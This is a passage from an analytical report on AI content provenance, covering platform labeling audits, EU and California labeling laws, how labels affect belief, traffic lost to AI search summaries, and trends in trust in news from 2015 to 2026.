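Most losses of provenance data don't require an attacker. Platforms usually convert uploads into smaller files, and the conversion often discards any attached data. According to The Verge's *Reality is losing the deepfake war*, one member of the group behind C2PA openly says the data is so easy to strip that platforms might do it by accident.

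Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, posted AI-generated files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded them again where the platform allowed it. Most of the original provenance signals had disappeared, and only those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could read survived. TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label back into the files, both as ordinary metadata and as a C2PA credential, so a platform can preserve this information if it chooses to.

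A watermark can carry an identifier that leads to a copy of the credential stored online, so software can recover the credential after a platform has dropped it. But credentials and watermarks don't help when the tool that made the content never added either one, or when a forger deliberately removes them.

### Who writes credentials and who shows them

AI companies have adopted marking fairly widely. Rijsbosch and colleagues made images and videos with ten popular tools on 21 September 2026. Six of the tools (Adobe, CapCut, Gemini, Grok, OpenAI and Runway) attached C2PA credentials that a public checker could verify. Gemini, OpenAI and Runway also added SynthID watermarks. Luma used only a visible mark. Kling AI, HappyHorse and Meta AI used only plain metadata, or plain metadata and a visible mark, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

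Progress on genuine photographs is harder to measure, because nobody seems to have counted how many news photographs reach readers with a working credential. That number matters most to the argument that synthetic content restores trust, because credentials on AI images help people reject fakes but do little to help them recognize genuine reporting. Among the early adopters, Leica released the first camera with built-in credentials in 2023, the BBC's verification team started adding them to some of its material in 2024, and Google's Pixel phones began attaching them to ordinary photographs in 2025.

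Platforms vary in what they show. LinkedIn displays the details of a credential if the file has one, according to LeeYouk. TikTok and YouTube list C2PA data among the signals they use to label AI content, while X doesn't disclose its methods. In 2024 YouTube introduced a note for videos whose credentials show that a camera captured them, but most labels still concern AI.

Instagram and YouTube put some AI labels only in a post's description, which takes one or two taps to reach. Of the labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found, 40% of those on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube were only in the description. Few people who are just scrolling are likely to see a label that takes two taps to reach, though none of the platforms seems to publish how many users open a label or a credential.

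### Audits of platform labels

Several groups have posted AI content on platforms to test whether it would be labeled. In 2025 The Washington Post put one AI-generated video on eight platforms. *Platform Transparency Falters*, an article on a video industry site, reports that only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-made, and that its notice was hard to find. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, published 516 AI posts on five platforms, which correctly labeled only 169 of them (33%). Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own tools.

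Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. In their test six months later, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files to each of three platforms and eight videos to YouTube. Of the 59 uploads, 36 (61%) received a label within 24 hours.

| Platform | Share labeled, Indicator, March 2026 | Share labeled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
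|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% |
| YouTube | about half | 63% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| X | not tested | 41% |

The jump on Instagram is large, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the two audits used different tools and the second was small. Two of the 17 files, both from Luma, had no machine-readable mark. The platforms labeled 34 of the 52 uploads of the other 15 files, or 65%.

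The remaining failures are hard to excuse. TikTok and YouTube say they read C2PA data, but they labeled none of OpenAI's files, which had plain metadata, a C2PA credential and a SynthID watermark. The IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, looked at the March audit and found another cause. Meta AI marked its images with an IPTC metadata field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently weren't checking. Instagram recognized some of these images, but the other three platforms did not.

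Files taken straight from an AI tool are also the easiest case. To study ordinary feeds, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts and had experts examine 500, of which 400 came from searches on subjects such as war, floods and Trump. The experts identified 43 deepfakes among those 400, and only 14 (33%) had a platform label. With so few deepfakes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 47%. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

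Their definition of a deepfake, which follows EU guidance, is broader than the one this report has used so far. It covers realistic content that resembles people or events that *could* exist, so an invented man walking down an invented street can count.

The experts classified a post as AI-generated only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the best fakes. Labels can help even careful viewers, since the platform had put an AI label on five posts in which the experts found no clear signs.

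Platforms may be able to label more fakes if they detect them themselves instead of relying on marks that others leave in a file. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, and the share of its posts with labels rose sharply for uploads from the following quarter. But detectors also make mistakes, and YouTube lets creators remove the labels this system adds, though not those based on more reliable signals.

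### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide AI tools to mark the tools' output in machine-readable form. People and organizations that use AI to make deepfakes must visibly disclose this, but the law exempts anyone acting in a purely personal capacity, which includes many social media users. These duties began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

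Shortly before the start date, the EU delayed the marking requirement until 2 December 2026 for tools already on the market, through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (Faegre Drinker, 2026). That deadline has passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which asks AI providers to use several layers of marking. The code had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). They include OpenAI, Google and Meta, but apparently none of the companies behind the other seven tools that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show by other means that their measures are adequate.

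The AI Act mostly doesn't cover platforms. The Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to reduce systemic risks such as threats to elections, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do this. Rijsbosch and colleagues describe labeling as a clear expectation but not a direct obligation, so platforms have considerable freedom to decide whom they ask to disclose AI use. For example, X doesn't require creators to label AI content, and Instagram's requirement doesn't cover images.

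California puts more of the burden on platforms. Its AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026 for AI providers with more than a million monthly users. On 30 September, SB 1000 amended the act, effective immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the amendment removed the user threshold, so the law now covers any generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. The amendment also removed the requirement to offer users a visible label. Providers must still embed hidden marks in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that reads them.

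Those tools may not work well. In August 2026, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors.

From 1 January 2027, large platforms in California must detect provenance data and show it to users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The version of the law in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.1* also forbids them to "knowingly strip" such data where keeping it is technically feasible. After three years of audits, a platform could hardly claim not to know that it was stripping the data. Companies that break the rules face penalties of $5,000 per violation per day.

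The last requirement to take effect covers cameras and other recording devices. From 1 January 2028, manufacturers that sell them in California must let users include provenance data in what they record, by default. A California Legislature analysis of a later bill describes the plan as AI companies marking their content as "fake," device makers marking theirs as "real," and platforms showing users both marks.

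### When the credential is missing

The last part of that plan could harm people whose genuine recordings have no credential. Suppose there are 100 real pictures and 100 fakes, and no fake carries a camera's credential. If 5% of the real pictures carry one, 95 real pictures and 100 fakes have none, so a picture without a credential has a 49% chance of being real. If 90% of the real pictures carry one, only 10 real pictures and 100 fakes have none, and the chance drops to 9%.

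A credential on a picture becomes useful much sooner. Suppose a few forgers get hold of valid signatures, so that one fake in a thousand carries a camera's credential, while only 5% of real pictures have one. If real and fake pictures are equally common, a picture with a credential is 50 times as likely to be real as fake, which means a 98% chance that it is real. Early adopters therefore benefit almost immediately, while the disadvantage to everyone else grows as adoption spreads.

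Credentials may lead viewers to distrust the witnesses whose footage matters most. Someone who films a shelling on an eight-year-old phone has no credential to offer, whatever the law requires of new phones in California. Suppose that 90% of genuine pictures worldwide carry credentials but only 5% of those from the witness's town do. If fakes never carry credentials and a clip is otherwise equally likely to be real or fake, the witness's clip has a 49% chance of being genuine. A distant viewer who knows only the worldwide rate would put the chance at 9%.

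Viewers also need stronger corroboration. The bank record in the earlier bribery example was 20 times likelier to exist if the accusation was true. That evidence would raise belief in the clip from 49% to 95%, but from 9% to only 67%. An official who wants to dismiss the clip could cite its missing credential, which sounds much more specific than saying that AI exists.

Platforms currently limit this harm by carelessly stripping credentials from pictures. If 90% of real pictures start with credentials but platforms strip four out of five, only 18% arrive with one, and a picture without a credential still has a 45% chance of being real. California's ban on stripping would make credentials far more useful and their absence more suspicious.

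Labels on fakes have the opposite effect, because they reduce the number of fakes among unmarked pictures. If 90% of real pictures carry credentials and 33% of fakes carry labels, the rate in the 2026 audit, an unmarked picture has a 13% chance of being real. If 90% of fakes carry labels, the chance returns to 50%. A missing mark is neutral evidence only if platforms label fakes as reliably as cameras attach credentials to real pictures, which seems a long way off.

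When a witness's clip has no record of its origin, a news editor can check it and publish it with the newsroom's own credential, which records who vouches for it. This helps only if the newsroom is willing to do the checking and viewers trust it.

### Whether labels sort trust or lower it

All of this assumes that readers respond sensibly to labels. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested a label on a representative sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Participants read a news article about universal basic income that resembled a BBC web page. For half of them, the article ended with an icon and a sentence attributing it to ChatGPT.

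The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also reduced interest in the policy, but had no clear effect on support for it or on general concern about misinformation. The result on general concern counts against the strongest version of the collapse argument, in which any reminder of AI makes people more anxious about everything they read. However, one label at the end of one article is a mild reminder.

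Wang and colleagues expected the label to do more damage among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, but it did less. More than half of the participants who received the explanation had heard little or nothing about the technology, so the penalty may partly have been a reaction to unfamiliarity. If so, it could shrink as people get used to AI. Everyone in the experiment read about the same policy, with no false article for comparison, so the study can't show whether labels help people tell true articles from false ones.

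Another experiment, by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, did include both true and false claims. According to LeeYouk's summary, AI labels reduced belief in false claims paired with AI-generated images. But they also made participants more skeptical of true claims paired with labeled AI images, and more willing to believe false claims paired with human-made images. Participants seem to have judged whether a claim was true by how its image was made, but an image's origin doesn't establish that. For example, a real photograph of an old flood can accompany a false claim about today's weather.

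Unlabeled fakes can benefit in the same way. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labeling some content increased belief in unlabeled, misleading AI content. Some increase in belief is reasonable. If platforms label 33% of fakes and no real pictures, then out of 100 of each, 100 real pictures and 67 fakes remain unlabeled. An unlabeled picture's chance of being real rises from 50% to 60%. It is a mistake to apply that figure to deliberate fakes, because their makers have probably removed the marks that lead to a label.

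Whether labeling helps can depend on how much of the material gets a label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a label cuts belief in a fake by 20 points, and that seeing labels elsewhere raises belief in each unlabeled fake by 5 points. Labeling then lowers average belief in fakes only if more than a fifth of them are labeled. If the rise is 10 points, the break-even share is a third, which is about the share of deepfakes that platforms labeled in the 2026 audit.

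The wording of a label also matters. LeeYouk describes research by Wittenberg and colleagues on labels that describe how a post was made and labels that warn that it may mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels that only mentioned AI did little to change people's intention to engage with the posts, while warnings were better at discouraging people from sharing them. But software can add an AI label by reading a credential, whereas a warning requires someone to judge the content.

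LeeYouk tested a more detailed approach during the 2026 conflict between the US and Iran. In a prototype feed, creators could show their source images and prompts, mark the parts of a picture that AI had changed, and build a public history of disclosures. Fifteen viewers each assessed nine posts about the conflict. They used the disclosures and histories, but thinking well of a creator's disclosure did not consistently lead them to trust what the picture showed. That is fairly encouraging, since an honest creator can still be wrong about a war. But the group was very small, and the researchers had asked them to examine posts that most people would scroll past.

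In another study, which LeeYouk cites, detailed disclosures about AI use in news articles led readers to check sources more often. They also reduced readers' trust and subscriptions, so publishers may have a commercial reason to disclose less, even though participants said they preferred detail.

Creators have similar reasons not to disclose their use of AI. Across 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, participants trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. LeeYouk interviewed a creator who made finance content for an Instagram magazine and used AI to extend images to fit the layout. The creator had not disclosed these edits, which seemed minor, and worried that viewers who saw an AI label would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past it.

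## Whether verified material is seen and paid for

A newspaper can sign every photograph it publishes and still lose its audience, because many readers find news through feeds and search pages that other companies control. It also has to pay its reporters even when few readers arrive.

### What a feed rewards

A typical feed estimates how likely a user is to watch, like, comment on or share each post. It multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds the results into a score and shows the posts with the highest scores first. Unless the company adds a separate penalty for false posts, accuracy affects a post's score only by changing how users are expected to react.

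Cheap generated content can outcompete reporting even when a feed strongly favors the reporting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reported video costs $2,000 to make and has a 5% chance of taking off, while a generated clip costs $1 and has a 0.1% chance. The feed favors the reported video by 50 to 1, but each hit costs $40,000 on average for reported videos and $1,000 for generated clips. The platform would have to cut the clips' chances by another factor of 40 to make the cost per hit equal. The volumes are already large. In *Your AI butler will serve you "factslop"*, the media consultant Katya Gorchinskaya cites an estimate that one network of fake news sites produces 3 million articles a year, while Reuters produces about 2 million.

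Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, ran an AI detector over 995,629 LinkedIn posts and compared each author's posts with one another. Each 0.1 rise in a post's AI score, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. If that held across the whole scale, a fully AI-written post would get about 16% more than a fully human one.

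Most of the difference came from length and links. Longer posts did better, and AI-assisted posts tended to be longer. Posts with a link got 17% less engagement than the same author's other posts, and AI-assisted posts had fewer links. The fifth of authors who used the most AI included a link in 12% of their posts, compared with 33% for the fifth who used the least. This is discouraging for verified material, because a link lets readers check a claim and brings visitors to the publisher. Authors choose when to use AI, so the study can't show that AI caused the extra engagement. It also can't separate the effect of readers' tastes from that of LinkedIn's ranking.

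A platform can reverse this pattern, as Deezer did by keeping AI tracks out of its recommendations. AI labels may also reduce engagement, as they did in TikTok research that Wu and colleagues cite, but platforms still leave many AI posts unlabeled.

### Announcements and measured results

Since 2025 the big platforms have announced many measures against slop, but outsiders have measured few of the results:

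| Platform | Some announced measures | Some measured results |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | No advertising income for mass-produced videos (July 2025) | 21% slop in Kapwing's new-account test |
| Meta | Less reach and no payments for Facebook accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's work (July 2025) | Instagram labeled 82% of AI test uploads |
| TikTok | A setting to see less AI content (November 2025) | 59% slop in Kapwing's test; 59% of AI test uploads labeled |
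| Pinterest | A setting to see fewer AI images in some categories (October 2025) | 67% of AI test uploads labeled |

None of these results shows whether the measures worked. Finding out would require running the same test before and after each change, and none of the four companies seems to have published such a comparison. The companies are still adding rules. Qué!'s *Meta, YouTube y el resto de plataformas declaran la guerra al contenido* (2026), published on 4 December, describes new labeling requirements, cuts to creators' income and reduced reach for synthetic posts.

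The companies do publish counts of what they remove. Ifeng's *先生成后治理* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a New York Times report, says that Google researchers described how YouTube cleared 130,000 low-quality channels in six months, and that Spotify removed 75 million spam tracks in a year. These are real clean-ups, but the counts don't show how much slop is left or how many people saw the removed material before it was taken down. YouTube also closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views, according to Constantin's *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (2026).

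Human creators who never show their faces told Constantin that the crackdown was hurting them too. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) compared platforms' written rules and found that only Pinterest and Vimeo let creators appeal when the platform mistakes human work for AI.

The platforms are also promoting synthetic content. In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, and YouTube built Google's video generator into Shorts. Paul Shovlin of Ohio University, quoted in the Ifeng article, says slop raised engagement on many platforms before it became a burden. Platforms therefore have good reason to remove the slop that annoys users and keep the slop they watch, regardless of whether it is true.

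### How AI summaries change clicks

Search engines used to send readers to publishers in return for using their pages. In May 2024, Google began showing American users AI Overviews, generated summaries that appear above the ordinary results and link to a few sources.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center study that tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

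People may be able to answer the questions that trigger a summary without clicking anyway. The researchers could not rule this out, although the difference in clicks remained after they allowed for the wording of the search and each person's habits. They also collected the results pages in April, so some people may have seen a different page when they searched in March.

A randomized experiment avoids both problems. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension hid every AI Overview for one group and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that triggered a summary, this group clicked on outside websites 0.61 times per search, compared with 0.38 for people who saw Google as usual, so the summaries cut clicks by 38%. The two groups hardly differed on searches that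 triggered no summary, as expected if the summaries caused the drop.

Summaries appeared on about 42% of searches, so the loss across all searches is roughly 16%. It came entirely from searches where the summary sat at the top of the page. People whose summaries were removed were just as satisfied with their searches, and over 95% noticed no change or weren't sure. In an August article, Agarwal and Sen put the cut at 39.8% and added that the remaining visits were neither longer nor more engaged than before, although Google has claimed that summaries send better visitors. A second experiment, by Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues, also found fewer referrals and no better experience for users (discussed in Lazuk, 2026).

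The participants were active Chrome users on desktop computers, so the figure for everyone could differ. In a much larger study, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions, whose readers mostly did not yet get AI Overviews. Search visits to the English versions fell by about 5% relative to the others, or some 100 million visits a month. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic is American. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their visits fell by 12% to 14%, which is fairly close to the 16% from the experiment. Google disputes the study's measure of visits, according to Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*.

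Google's summaries don't hurt every site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a study by Zhang and colleagues in which comments on Reddit increased, perhaps because the summaries cite Reddit so often.

Chatbots send readers to other sites even less often. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Part of the gap doesn't hurt publishers, since someone who asks ChatGPT to draft an email wouldn't have visited a newspaper for that anyway. But sites that depend on advertising also got a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's. Five to seven months after people started using ChatGPT, they were searching less on ordinary search engines, by about 39% of their earlier average.

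### What publishers report

Publishers report larger losses than the experiments suggest. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the British competition regulator that clicks fell by as much as 89%, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The trade body Digital Content Next reported losses of 1% to 25% among 19 members in May and June 2025, and Google says that total clicks have been "relatively stable." The 89% fall probably describes the worst-affected searches, while a company-wide figure includes all searches.

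AI can't be the only cause of the decline in news sites' traffic. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review, and AI Overviews existed for only the last year of that period. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that direct visits to news sites also fell after May 2024, which a change in Google's results doesn't easily explain.

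Small publishers have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Briefly's *Google's AI Referalls Tank, Sending Far Less Traffic to Online Publishers* cites data from the analytics company Chartbeat in which search traffic fell by about 60% for small publishers, 47% for mid-sized ones and 22% for large ones.

The New York Times is the best evidence that a trusted name can still make money. It had 13.2 million digital-only subscribers in the third quarter of 2026, 12.4% more than a year earlier, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *New York Times adds 420,000 digital subscribers in third quarter*. Revenue from them rose by 14.6%, to $421.3 million. Yet the average subscriber paid only 1.4% more than the year before, as 久遠 (2026), in *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に*, reports. Nearly all of the growth came from having more subscribers, so there is little sign that each one now values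 the paper more. (Introductory discounts for new subscribers may hide some of a rise.)

The growth is also hard to attribute to fakes. The Times was adding subscribers quickly before ChatGPT existed. It also sells games, recipes and sports coverage along with its reporting, whereas few local papers have a crossword that people will pay for. Google's share of the Times's traffic has fallen from 44% to 35.5% in three years.

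### Books, where buyers can't tell

Novelists compete with synthetic text more directly than news publishers do, because AI-generated novels are sold in the same shop as theirs. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran a detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon and matched the results with sales. Books with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI made up 20% of the titles but earned 11.3% of the revenue. Books with no detected AI text made up 62.9% of the titles and earned 72.5%, or about twice as much per book on average as the heavily flagged ones.

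That advantage has been shrinking. The share of sales going to AI-heavy books rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. In seven of eight genres, books with no detected AI text released in 2025 earned less in their first 90 days on sale than those released in 2023. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI arrived last and spread least, and earnings rose by 35%. This pattern is consistent with cheap books spreading readers' money more thinly, but the study is observational, and earnings might have fallen for other reasons, such as more human competitors.

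None of the 14,419 books came with a disclosure of whether it contained AI text, so the study can't show whether buyers would have paid more for a novel labeled as human-written.

Chakrabarty and colleagues did not count writers who gave up. Among 385 authors who kept publishing AI-heavy books after their first, 287 increased their output, so part of the flood comes from existing writers changing how they work.

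*Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?* (2024) presents an economic model in which human creators never disappear entirely. A human creator earns R − C, where R is the value of the work and C is its cost. An AI user earns r(λ) − c, where λ is the share of creators who are human and c is the cost of using AI. AI output is worth more when there is more human work to learn from, so r rises with λ and is zero when λ is zero. People switch between the two until both pay the same, and λ can't reach zero.

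But λ can get small. Suppose R is 10, C is 6, c is 0.5 and r(λ) is 9λ. Human and synthetic creators then each earn 4 when half of creators are human. If AI answers take visits worth 2 away from the human creators and nothing else changes, the human share at which both earn the same falls to 28%, so human reporting survives with about half as many people doing it.

### Loyal readers against lost visitors

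Publishers disagree about whether AI could help or hurt news organizations. Cramer (2026), in *Battling the AI sloppification of the internet with authenticity*, argues that slop gives media companies a chance to rebuild trust by emphasizing human expertise, and cites a survey in which 62% of people were comfortable with entirely human-made news and 12% with news made entirely by AI. Gorchinskaya argues that AI answers will starve the newsrooms they draw on, until most of what remains comes from people with something to sell or a reason to lie.

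Digital Content Next published both Cramer's article and figures on its members' traffic losses, and publishers stand to profit from both. The article's argument appeals to subscribers and advertisers, and the traffic losses support lawsuits and demands for payment. Google has an equal interest in reporting that clicks are stable. The randomized experiments deserve more weight than either side's figures, and they support part of Gorchinskaya's case.

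Both arguments can be right, and a simple calculation shows which effect would win. Suppose a newspaper has 100,000 subscribers, loses 3% of them each month and replaces those 3,000 with people who found it through search. If search visits fall, fewer people join, and the total shrinks until the number leaving each month matches the number joining. Now suppose that fear of fakes also makes subscribers more loyal, by as much as the quiz at Süddeutsche Zeitung did, which cut cancellations by about 29%. These are the totals that the newspaper would eventually settle at:

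| Fall in search visits | Cancellations unchanged | Cancellations down 29% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 141,000 |
| 16% (the experiment, all searches) | 84,000 | 119,000 |
| 22% (large publishers) | 78,000 | 110,000 |
| 60% (small publishers) | 40,000 | 57,000 |

The newspaper gains subscribers if cancellations fall by a larger percentage than search visits do. On these numbers, a large publisher gains subscribers and a small one loses nearly half of them, even with the extra loyalty. The table probably overstates the case for restoration, because it assumes that a one-off result among one paper's devoted readers would hold everywhere and last for years. It also leaves out advertising, which falls with every lost visit. However, few papers get all their new subscribers from search, so the table may also overstate the losses.

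Policy could change whether verified material is seen and paid for. In September 2025 an American judge declined to let publishers keep their work out of Google's AI products because no publisher had testified (Radsch, 2026, *No Cure Without Evidence?*). Regulators in the European Union, Britain, Brazil and India are now examining the issue. Google has since introduced an opt-out, but Agarwal and Sen doubt it will restore much traffic, because a summary built from other outlets' articles still keeps people from clicking.

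Google also pays for some content through a licensing pilot with about 400 publishers, including The Washington Post and the Financial Times. Licensing can replace lost advertising income, but it doesn't introduce a newspaper to future subscribers, and small outlets have little power to negotiate. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that sells as much AI content as it can without driving creators away. In this model, paying creators to stay may backfire by letting the platform sell more AI content.

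## Trust in news and news habits from 2015 to 2026

Publishers' accounts show who pays for news but little about the rest of the public. Surveys have tracked the public's trust and news habits for more than a decade. If the restoration argument is right, surveys since about 2023 should show people trusting established news organizations more relative to social feeds, using them more and paying for them more often. If the collapse argument is right, surveys should show trust in nearly every source falling at once.

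### The Digital News Report

The largest of these surveys is the Digital News Report from the Reuters Institute (2026), a research center at the University of Oxford. For the latest edition, the polling company YouGov questioned almost 100,000 people in 48 markets (mostly countries). Of these, 37% said they trust most news most of the time, the lowest share since the series began in 2015. The share who worry about false news rose by four percentage points in a year, to 62%.

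News habits have also moved away from publishers. For the first time, more people get news from social media and video platforms (54%) than from news organizations' own sites and apps (51%). Only 17% of people pay for online news, about the same as before, and interest in news has fallen by 13 points since 2021.

Taken alone, these figures look more like collapse than restoration, but the timing makes it harder to blame AI. Trust was 38% in early 2020, rose to 44% in 2021 during the pandemic, and had fallen to 40% by early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. It then stayed at 40% for three editions in a row, while synthetic text grew from a novelty to about half of new articles. Trust fell three points only in 2026. The drop could be a delayed reaction, since convincing synthetic video arrived late in that period. But the 2026 figure is just one point below the 2020 figure, and the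 list of countries has changed a little between editions.

News avoidance also rose mostly before ChatGPT existed. The share of people who said they sometimes or often avoid the news was 29% in 2017, 38% in early 2022 and 40% in 2025. They mostly said that the news put them in a bad mood or that there was too much of it, so avoidance is a poor measure of doubt about fakes. It is still a problem for the argument that synthetic content will restore trust, because people who were already leaving can't easily become customers for more reliable news.

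### How trust can fall when no source loses any

The institute points out that average trust can fall while trust in established brands stays steady, because people get more of their news from places they trust less. For example, if 60% of people rely on sources that half of their users trust, and 40% rely on sources that a quarter of their users trust, average trust is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40%. If some people switch and the split becomes 50/50, the average drops to 37.5%, although no source has lost any trust. That drop is nearly as big as the real one between 2025 and 2026.

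The 25-point difference between the two kinds of source is realistic, at least in the United States, where 62% of adults have some trust in national news organizations and 38% in social media. But to explain a full three-point drop, 12% of the public would have to switch in a single year, which seems too fast. Some of the drop is therefore probably a real loss of trust. (The 54% and 51% can't go straight into the calculation, because many people use both platforms and news sites.)

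Established brands have also lost trust in some places. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026) covers 48 American outlets, most of which lost trust over the year. A handful gained a little, generally within the margin of error, and the ranking hardly changed. If fakes were making reliable outlets more valuable to Americans, a few of the most trusted outlets should have made clear gains.

If switching explained the whole drop, newspapers would have done nothing to lose trust. But the public would still have moved toward sources it trusts less, which would count against the restoration argument.

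Lower average trust can also reflect good judgment, since people who have replaced a careful newspaper with strangers' videos are right to be less willing to say that most news is trustworthy.

### The American rebound

A Gallup poll conducted between 1 and 17 September 2026 found that 33% of Americans trust the mass media a great deal or a fair amount, up from a record low of 28% a year earlier. Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, attributes the rise mainly to Republicans. The share rose from 8% to 22% among Republicans and slipped from 51% to 50% among Democrats, according to Fischer (2026), in *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*. Republicans are a little over a quarter of American adults, so their 14-point increase accounts for nearly four points of the five-point overall rise.

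Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) describes a larger survey, of 5,193 adults, from the same month. In it, the share with at least some trust in national news organizations rose from 44% to 50% among Republicans and Republican leaners, and from 69% to 73% among Democrats and Democratic leaners.

The apparent disagreement between the two polls about Democrats is probably due to sampling error. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 people for this poll, fewer than 300 of them Democrats, so its margin of error on a one-year change among Democrats is around eight points. A measured drop of one point is therefore compatible with a real gain of four. The jump among Republicans is far too large to be sampling error.

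Pew's figures since 2016 put the rebound in perspective. These are the percentages of American adults with at least some trust in information from each source, and the last row gives the gap between national news and social media:

| Source | Feb 2016 | Aug 2022 | March 2025 | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National news organizations | 76 | 61 | 67 | 56 | 62 |
| Local news organizations | 82 | 71 | 80 | 70 | 75 |
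| Social media sites | 34 | 33 | 41 | 37 | 38 |
| Gap in points | 42 | 28 | 26 | 19 | 24 |

Trust in national news is almost exactly where it was in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. It rose over the past year, but regained only about half of what it had lost in the six months before that. Pew has changed the question's wording over the years, so the comparison with 2016 is rough.

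The gap between trust in news organizations and trust in social media is the best test of the restoration argument here, because readers who sort sources by reliability should trust news organizations more and feeds less. That mostly didn't happen between 2022 and 2025. Trust in all three kinds of source had risen by March 2025 and fallen by September, which looks more like a change of mood than a judgment about any of them. Over the four years, trust in social media rose five points and trust in national news rose one, even though synthetic content was spreading rapidly through feeds.

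In the past year, however, trust in national news rose six points, local news five and social media only one, so the gap widened as the restoration argument predicts. It widened more among adults under 30, who a year earlier had trusted national news and social media about equally. Their trust in national news rose from 51% to 60%, while their trust in social media changed little and is now 52%. Older people have long trusted national news more than social media. Among those 65 and over, 70% have some trust in national news and 25% in social media.

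There is a hint of restoration in one country over one year, which might be the start of a trend. Trust also seemed to be recovering in March 2025, but six months later trust in national news had fallen by 11 points.

### Why polls give such different levels

Polls from 2026 can be used to argue either that Americans trust the news or that they don't. *Maybe America's trust problem isn't as dire as it looks* (Radcliffe and Burton, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC and USAFacts in which no source of information did better than 27%. In Gallup's June poll on confidence in institutions, newspapers and television news ranked near the bottom (Gallup, 2026).

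| Poll | What counted as trust | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, September | A lot of trust or some trust in national news organizations | 62% |
| Gallup, September | A great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media | 33% |
| AP-NORC and USAFacts, July to August | A great deal or quite a bit of trust in public TV or radio | 27% |
| Gallup, June | A great deal or quite a lot of confidence in newspapers | 17% |

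Much of the difference comes from how the polls count the middle answer. In Gallup's June poll, another 35% had "some" confidence in newspapers. Including them, as Pew does with its own "some," would raise Gallup's figure from 17% to 52%. None of these shares is the true level of trust, and only changes within the same series mean much.

Survey answers also depend on what people take "the media" to mean. Gallup asks whether newspapers, television and radio report the news "fully, accurately and fairly." According to Axios' *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (2025), 62% of Republicans had no trust at all in the mass media in 2025. Some of them presumably watch Fox News. A person can think that "the media" lies and still believe a favorite channel completely, which is closer to misplaced trust than to cynicism.

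For the collapse argument to hold, people must also disbelieve their own sources. Low numbers in such polls can't show that, because the questions are about the media in general. AP-NORC's respondents still ranked traditional media above the other sources, including social media and governments.

### Why these series can't isolate AI

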